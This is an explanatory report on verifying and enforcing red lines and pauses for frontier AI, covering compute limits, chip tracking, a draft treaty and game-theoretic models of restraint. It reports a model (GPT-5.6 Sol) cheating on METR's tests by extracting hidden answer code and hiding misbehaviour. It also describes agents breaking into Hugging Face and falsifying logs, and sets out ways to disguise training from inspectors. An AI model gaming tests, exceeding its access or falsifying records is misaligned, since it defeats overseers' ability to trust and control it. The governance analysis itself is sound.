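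The table can't show what caused the results. Its seven cases were chosen because they are well known, so it may leave out many calls for a moratorium that failed immediately and were forgotten. The cases also differ in several ways. The Montreal Protocol had trade limits, a fund, substitutes and a cooperative main producer, and nobody can test whether it would have worked without one of them. Governments may also have written strong rules for ozone because the problem was manageable, in which case that manageability explains part of the success that seems to come from the rules.

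Frontier AI doesn't match any row of the table well. It has few leading developers, as recombinant DNA research had few laboratories in 1974, but a long halt could cost each developer billions of dollars. Iran is the only case here that combines few parties with such high stakes.

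## Can anyone tell whether a line has been crossed?

Outsiders could probably detect the largest training runs with existing methods, but they would struggle to find a run that used only a thousand chips. No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Misbehaviour in use often stays hidden until the developer reports it or a victim notices.

Each of these needs different evidence. Testers have to examine a model to learn what it can do. To learn what a developer is training, inspectors need to know where its chips are and what those chips are running. Learning how a system behaves in use requires a reliable record of its actions.

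### What a failed test leaves open

If a model guides an amateur through a difficult laboratory task, the testers know it has that ability, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do so with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Someone else might write a better prompt or connect the model to a specialist database. Many models also do better when they run for longer before answering, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats as a second way of increasing capability, besides more training. The result therefore depends partly on how much computing power the testers can afford, and someone who stole the model's weights could keep trying long after the official test ended.

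If a red line says no system should be *able* to do something, one test in which a system does it shows that the developer has crossed the line, but no number of failed attempts shows that it hasn't.

The scoring can matter as much as the test. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon is counted in human working time, not in how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

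| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety framework required a pause at 40 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the other two. Even the first reading would be uncertain, because its interval extends to 40 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The scoring therefore also affects which model looks most advanced.

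More than one of these methods can be justified. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, so a threshold for research ability should probably count the attempt as a failure. But breaking into the test takes skill, so for a cyberattack threshold the same attempt is evidence that the model is dangerous. A commitment should specify in advance how to score cheating, because otherwise the developer can choose the method it prefers.

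METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. That may well be right, but the judgement depends partly on scores that OpenAI itself supplied.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

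### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators have less to lose than the developer if a model turns out to be dangerous. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, along with its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and information about internal incidents. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

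Good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence about monitoring in the rest. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover.

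METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them. Finding out whether it had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't include.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could have that access. They could see which tests staff had skipped or whether the monitoring was switched on. But they would need a guaranteed right to stay and to publish. Otherwise the company could remove them after an unwelcome finding, and they might go easy on people they work with every day.

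Whistleblowers can reveal what a company keeps from both kinds of evaluator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among the few methods that are ready to use, since they need no new technology. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Three researchers might keep quiet about a bad test result, but a computing centre is harder to hide because it also needs builders, electricians and chip suppliers.

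### The MIRI draft treaty

A large training run leaves physical traces, so governments could police training without first agreeing on what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this idea. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

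Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft sets four main limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24, would have been illegal.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data.
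- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This rule is for the 50 to 100 models that were already above the main limit, many of which anyone can download.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The 16-chip limit supports the first two limits, which cover new training runs. An unmonitored group running 16 H100s at half their top speed could reach the approval level of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

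### How inspectors would find a large run

Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two: checking what known computing centres are doing, and making sure there are no hidden ones. A full system would work roughly like this:

1. **Track new chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site.
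2. **Account for existing chips.** Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, and inspectors would compare the registers with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had located only the sites that held about 15 percent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones.
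3. **Look for undeclared sites.** An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see.
4. **Inspect suspicious buildings.** An aluminium smelter uses similar amounts of power, so a satellite image may not be enough. Anyone who walked inside would know at once which it was.
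5. **Check what the chips are doing.** The operator declares its work, and inspectors rerun samples of it on computers that both sides trust. They can also use power meters to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third step to fail first as the limits get lower, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. They think monitored sites are easier to control, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort.

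The next table shows which sites Scher and colleagues consider easy to find and how long each site would take to reach two limits. The times are based on every chip running at half its top speed, though large clusters lose some efficiency in practice.

| H100 chips at the site | Power for the chips alone | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Very difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
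| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Strict limits on training compute are much harder to verify than generous ones. In 12 days, a thousand chips in a building that satellites might miss could complete a training run that the MIRI draft bans. The same chips would need three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's main duties begin.

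### Telling training from ordinary use

The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models for their customers. Inspectors would need to distinguish this use, called inference, from training, preferably without reading the customers' data or copying the model.

One way to tell is to measure a chip's power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took 930 five-second samples of the power use of one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their method separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the program updated the weights.

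At that accuracy, a meter would mislabel about 500 samples a day for each chip, so inspectors need to look for patterns over hours. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a meter that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps. In results based on modelled power use, it caught most disguised runs within a day. Runs using the best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but they needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. That is a real deterrent for now, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about seven months of progress would offset the extra compute.

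These methods are still far from reliable enough for a government to depend on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, includes a detector that learns without examples of training. Such a detector might catch a disguise that nobody has recorded before, but the experiment again used a single chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more of their ability while running.

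Inspectors could also record a computing centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the building, along with the time. If a dispute arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The inspectors would not need to understand the traffic when they recorded it, but the method only works for buildings they know about.

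### What would escape

A developer could split a training run between many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists advances in this technique among the main difficulties in verification. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the unusual data transfers such splitting requires, though a competent developer might disguise them.

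Smuggled chips would make a violation easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A single site with 100,000 chips would be obvious, but a hundred buildings with 1,000 each might not be.

Governments may also refuse to admit inspectors to military computing centres. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes the draft easier for governments to accept. But a military site is an obvious place for a secret state project, so rivals would have good reason to distrust the exception.

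Chip monitoring can't undo a violation either. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary portable drive. A state that trained a forbidden model and then deleted it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

### How a compute limit decays

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year, even if everybody obeys it.

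If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, then after two years a fixed compute limit would allow models that once needed 9 to 36 times as much compute (3² to 6²). A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would originally have taken between 9 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The true rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the factor after two years would be 3,600.

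To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to between about 1.1 × 10^23 and 2.8 × 10^22. But the 16 chips that anyone may run unmonitored could reach those limits in about 81 and 20 days, respectively. To keep the original two-year barrier, members would have to monitor clusters of one or two chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten's weakest step would become unworkable well before the threshold fell that low.

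Someone must therefore be able to change the numbers quickly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They argue that without such a ban, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers. They would verify the ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. This seems possible while only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

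Verifying limits on AI research would be much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something to look for. But if AI systems take over more of the research, as developers hope, tracking people will reveal much less.

### How systems behave in use

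A ban on a behaviour may be easy to check when the behaviour is public. For example, a regulator can pose as a customer and ask a chatbot whether it is human. It is much harder to find out what an agent did on a company's own servers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Logs are poor evidence if the system under investigation can change them.

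Governments mostly depend on companies to report such incidents. Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would each need to make reporting mandatory at home before they could usefully warn each other. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo would probably include an agent that gains unauthorised access to a website in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke into a website and damaged nothing would count under Triolo's threshold but not under the one Chan expects.

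Checking every use of a model would be more intrusive. Many AI companies already look for customers who are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough these checks are. To find out, a government would need access to private conversations, or to a system that could examine them without revealing their contents.

### Which red lines could states verify now?

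States could verify a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, at least when the weights are released openly, because anyone can see that happen. They could also catch chatbots that claim to be human. With inspectors on site, they could probably enforce a limit of around 10^26 FLOP per run, since a run that size needs either a very large site or a very long time.

Checking a limit near 10^24 would require better ways to find small sites and recognise disguised training. Checking a limit on self-improvement would require routine access to developers' internal research, and probably to their staff. Tests can reveal violations of bans on self-replication and on help with weapons, but they can't prove compliance.

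The ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has wide support but is among the hardest red lines to verify. No satellite can show whether an officer or a program gave an order, and inspecting launch systems would expose the secrets that made states resist weapons inspections. For now, each government has to rely on its intelligence agencies and on its rivals' interest in keeping control of their own weapons.

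### Where experts disagree

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The three technical methods use security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats can get round these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more confident, calling verification "likely feasible", even very soon, but says most of its methods need years of development first.

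Part of the disagreement is about what an agreement should cover. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. Running 5,000 H100s for three months would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 40 times the threshold for the MIRI ban. Their relative optimism is therefore weak evidence that anyone could enforce the MIRI draft, which has to account for clusters of 17 chips.

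Baker and colleagues also distinguish whether a developer obeyed a technical rule from whether the rule made anyone safer. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed under its limit, yet the model could still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues respond by setting the limit low, which leaves more room for error but makes small sites a problem.

They also have a fallback for the years before better monitoring exists. If inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch them off while the inspectors watch. This needs no new technology, but it would stop the permitted services running on those chips, so every gap in monitoring would make the treaty more expensive for its members.

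## Why would a party keep its promise once keeping it is costly?

Even perfect monitoring only reveals a breach. A party has little reason to keep its promise if it expects to gain more by breaking it than it would lose when caught. The hardest case is a race in which a short period of cheating could win a lasting lead, because the others may find out too late to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain.

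### A game of restraint

Suppose two developers, or two countries, agree to hold back. In each period, say a quarter, each party either holds back or races. Each gets *R* if both hold back and *P* if both race. If only one races, it gets *T* and the other gets nothing. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both race.

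If the two parties played only once, both would race. If the game continues, each can hold back as long as the other does, and race permanently once it discovers a breach. How well this threat works depends on how much the parties care about the future. Let *d* be the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period.

A party that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A party that breaks it gets *T* for the *L* periods before the other finds out, and *P* in every period after that. This is worth [*T*(1 − *d*^*L*) + *P* × *d*^*L*]/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

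*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is the cheat's extra gain in each period before discovery, and the bottom is how much worse off the cheat is in each period afterwards. The table gives the lowest value of *d* at which the agreement holds.

| Payoffs | Breach hidden for 1 period | Breach hidden for 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| *T* = 13, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
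| *T* = 5, *R* = 3, but the cheat still gets 2.5 after discovery | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| *T* = 2, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | Any value | Any value |

In the first row, a gain at the time of discovery must be worth at least half as much as the same gain today. This is easy to satisfy if discovery takes three months, but harder if it takes a year. With the larger prize in the second row, the later gain must be worth at least 83 percent as much.

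A party's *d* can be low because the party is impatient, or because the agreement might end for an unrelated reason, such as an election or a third developer overtaking both parties. Suppose a party values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's, which makes *d* about 0.97 per quarter. If the agreement also has a 20 percent chance of collapsing each quarter, *d* falls to 0.78, which is too low to sustain an agreement in which breaches stay hidden for a year.

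A lasting lead makes restraint harder in two ways. It increases *T*, and it weakens the punishment, because a party that has cheated its way far enough ahead loses little when the other party starts racing again. In the third row, the cheating party keeps part of its advantage after discovery. If it kept enough to get 3 or more in every later period, no value of *d* below 1 would sustain the agreement.

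This could happen if a developer secretly used each model to build the next. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At that rate, three months of hidden work would bring nearly as much progress as six months without AI's help.

The model leaves out mistakes. Real monitors raise false alarms, and a party that responded to any alarm by racing permanently would soon destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. A more forgiving response avoids this but reduces the penalty for cheating.

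### If both sides prefer restraint

In the last row, a party does worse by racing alone than under joint restraint, even while its racing goes undetected. A developer might rank the outcomes this way if it thought it could lose control of the model it was racing to build. Cheating then brings no gain, so detection hardly matters.

Both parties may still race, because a party that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff for being left behind is -3 instead of 0, this threshold rises to 80 percent. The parties need reassurance more than punishment, and open inspections or a public first step can provide that reassurance.

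People in the industry disagree about which game they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in July that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", but that is consistent with either game, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both. The games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped.

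Whether a party keeps its promise may depend on how much restraint the agreement requires. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, a party has less to gain by breaking the agreement (a smaller gap between *T* and *R*) under a mild limit than under a full stop, so the mild limit is easier to sustain.

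### Reputation, sanctions and law

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose voters, staff or customers, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. Suppose that *T* is 13, a breach stays hidden for one period, and *d* is 0.7. The agreement would normally fail, because *d* must be at least 0.83. An audience cost of about 7.6, suffered once when a breach is discovered, would be enough to prevent this. That is roughly two and a half times what a party gets from a period of joint restraint, so mild embarrassment would not be enough.

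Amodei thinks reputation works well in the market for staff. In the second part of his essay on pacing, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. A company can also take an interest in a practice but abandon it once it becomes a burden. Anthropic's reputation did not stop it from dropping its promise to pause.

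Audience costs also depend on the audience noticing a broken promise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill. This is a good test because the audience could easily see a refusal.

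Shareholders may punish a company for keeping a costly promise. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors did not immediately treat the delay as a disaster.

Sanctions deter cheating by leaving the cheat worse off after discovery than in an ordinary race. If losing access to chips reduced the cheat's payoff from 1 to −1 in every later period, the required *d* in the 13-point case would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. But sanctions deter only if a party can avoid them by complying. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits met this condition because a country could escape them by joining.

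A law can bind every developer in a country at once, so none has to fear being the only one there to slow down. Competition law can prevent developers from arranging this among themselves, because an agreement between rivals to produce less may be an illegal cartel. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They can both be right, since a company is free to slow its own work but takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors on a shared pace.

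### Pledges that depend on others

A developer can protect itself from falling behind by promising to pause only if enough others do. For example, suppose two of five developers would pause if at least one other did, the third needs two others, the fourth needs three, and the fifth needs all four. If each waits for the others to pause first, nobody pauses, although a joint pause would satisfy all five. They can avoid this by signing pledges that take effect together once enough have signed to meet everyone's conditions.

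Now suppose all five insist on unanimity. One refusal releases everybody, and the other four can each claim they were willing. A developer that wanted to look responsible without slowing down could choose this condition because it expected someone to refuse.

A condition is more likely to lead to restraint if it specifies who must join, what they must do, by when, and who will decide whether they have done it. "We will slow down if others do" specifies none of this. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". The developers would still have to agree on the specific terms.

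A party can also pause first and stay paused only if others follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is simpler than negotiating a definition with others.

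With the payoffs in the first row of the table, a company that pauses alone for one period gets 1 less than it would by racing. If the others then join, it gains 2 in every later period, which is worth about 10.5 today when *d* is 0.84. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the others join is above about 10 percent. If the payoff from pausing alone were −5 instead of 0, the chance would have to be at least 57 percent. Irving's plan is therefore most attractive for a short pause by a company with a secure lead.

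Irving also disputes the common assumption that conditional pauses are easier to obtain than unconditional ones. To honour a conditional pledge, executives must judge what their rivals are doing and how they will react. The evidence for this is usually ambiguous, and he doubts that companies tend to act on ambiguous evidence.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

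The letter's signatories say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They say competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

Better tools would shorten *L*, the time before anyone discovers a breach, so the request makes sense in either game. But no signatory promised to slow down once the tools existed. The letter could therefore lead to a joint limit or let each company keep racing while waiting for the government.

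Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues against an international agreement because China would sign it and ignore it, so only the United States would slow down. The article also says that AI progress produces nothing satellites can see, which is mistaken about the largest computing centres but fair about small sites.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a more definite plan on 12 September. He wants to slow the improvement of AI models without stopping it, and divides the work into steps according to whose cooperation each needs:

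1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

For the last step, Amodei thinks the easiest measure to agree on would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

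The first step spread quickly. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. However, Mowshowitz says companies have given less access than an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies were thus willing to copy the measure where it was fairly easy for them, but held back where it threatened their interests.

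The other steps met resistance. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" and Demis Hassabis expressed support. But President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he meant it literally, he sees a very large *T* and little value in sharing the outcome.

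Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that China's state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Part of the hostility was predictable. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei's essay also included requests that Washington not sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and that it stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. The plan offered China joint restraint on terms that would keep it behind, which makes *R* smaller for China than for the United States. The newspaper has its own reasons to portray the plan as an attack, but a Chinese official who accepted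 all of Amodei's warnings could still have rejected his terms.

Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. In November he went further and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the risk that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question is fair because the answer would show whether his opposition depends on others refusing to join, as China might. If it does, diplomats could try to get them to agree.

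### Would China negotiate in good faith?

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not keep such a promise. He says China is about eight months behind the United States, believes it can catch up, and sees safety talks, such as those in Geneva in 2024, as a way to obtain American technology. He also considers China's arms control record poor and notes that China has had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first agreements. He thinks nobody could verify an agreement even if China signed one.

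McGuire would keep any dialogue narrow and close the loopholes in US export controls until the American lead reached 18 to 24 months. Chinese leaders would then have more reason to want limits on American AI, and would fear "detection and reprisal" if they cheated. In the game, his aim is to lower China's payoff from continuing to race. When a breach stays hidden for one period, the required *d* is 0.80 if China expects a payoff of 2.5 from racing because it hopes to catch up, but 0.50 if it expects only 1.

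A drawback of his plan is that the further ahead the United States gets, the more it gives up by slowing down. Trump already cites the US lead as a reason to continue. Export controls also give China no reason to comply if they stay in place whatever it does. Washington could instead release chips in stages, to monitored sites, as China met its obligations. China would keep the chips if it later left the agreement, as North Korea kept its plutonium, but small stages would limit the loss.

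Supporters of an agreement reply that it need not rely on good faith. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause although the supporter is proposing a mutual one. Under the supporter's plan, each country would monitor the other's data centres. The countries would agree in advance on a red line that would trigger the pause and on the controls that must be in place before it ends. People could keep using existing chatbots during the pause.

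The supporter also claims that China has more reason to pause because it is losing. McGuire concludes from the same gap that it has less. Who is right depends on what Chinese leaders expect. They would gain from a pause if they think China will otherwise stay behind, but would give up a future lead if they think it will overtake its rival. Outsiders can't observe those expectations directly, but they would learn more from China's response to an offer with specific terms than from another general dialogue.

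McGuire's point about verification is stronger for small training runs and research inside companies than for the largest runs. His claim that a bigger lead would make China comply also relies on detecting violations. Better American models might help to expose cheating, but letting inspectors in would still mean giving up some secrecy.

### What happens below the line

A risk threshold permits any number of models that fall below it. Suppose a rule allows each new model to carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and ten developers each release four models a year at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 33 percent (1 − 0.99^40), even though every developer has obeyed the rule. The limit on each model therefore needs to be much stricter than the total risk society would accept.

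Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that case-by-case rules can work at all, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They warn that companies could continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

One reply is to set thresholds well below the level considered dangerous and to count the combined risk of all models. Another is that a ban has the same problem. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, so someone would have to decide how close to that level a system may come. Neither reply helps much if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield believe. Their doubt about the tests is the better argument for stopping earlier.

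### Edging up to it

Parties can also use what strategists call salami tactics, approaching a line in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Ending an agreement hurts the party that ends it, so that party will tolerate a breach that harms it less than a return to racing would. If a developer exceeds a limit by 2 percent and nobody reacts, it can treat the new level as normal and add another 2 percent. After 35 such steps, it is at twice the original limit.

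A threat to race permanently is useless against a party that exceeds its limit by 2 percent, because nobody would carry it out over so small a breach. Small, prompt penalties are more believable. For example, the parties could reduce the offender's next allowance by twice the excess and end the agreement only for serious breaches. They could also measure every increase against the original limit instead of the latest level.

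Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, sees a similar danger in the waiting periods Amodei proposes between model generations. He says the plan would let the industry "get dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

If training takes 60 days and each model must help build the next, a developer with no wait could produce about six generations a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would reduce this to about five, and the 90-day wait that Amodei suggests for the law would reduce it to between two and three. The longer wait would make a real difference, but it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. A developer whose models improved three times as much in each generation would still progress faster than before.

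The safety thresholds in Amodei's plan could limit the size of the steps, but the thresholds have no values yet, so Yoon's objection stands for now. Anthropic says it may lengthen its own wait over time.

### Pause now, or on a condition?

Critics of conditional commitments say the commitments diverted effort that could have slowed AI directly. Talented people designed tests and company policies when they could have been pressing for liability laws, licences or limits on data centres, and telling politicians plainly how dangerous they thought AI was. Meanwhile, companies could cite a promise about the future as a reason to change nothing now.

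Defenders of conditional commitments answer that proposals for an immediate pause won almost no political support, so the commitments had little to displace. Testing models and adding safeguards changed how companies behave, and this approach became part of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Nobody can know what would have happened if the effort had gone elsewhere. Defenders can point to more enacted rules, but critics can fairly reply that none of those rules sets a level at which every developer must stop.

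The two sides also disagree about timing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Some critics accept that a short early pause would have achieved little by itself, but think it would have made later pauses easier to arrange.

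People also disagree about whether to stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies and their employees to stop regardless of what others do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one the world will need people inside the leading companies who take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz replies that people who think they are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and that quitting in public works. The calls for a slowdown in September did follow the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, though the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the industry.

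Irving's temporary pause avoids part of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and can resume. It does not satisfy people who think building such a system is wrong even if a rival would otherwise build it first.

An immediate pause can have conditions too. Besides its permanent ban, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders says that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Development would stay paused for as long as politicians argued about the rules. A conditional commitment lets it continue while experts argue about whether a model has met the trigger, so the choice between the two matters most when the evidence is unclear.

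Delay under the bill could be very long, and patients waiting for new treatments would be among those harmed. Amodei always asked what developers would do with the extra time from a pause. Anthropic now has a partial answer from its own six-week delay. It says that moving staff to security work helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
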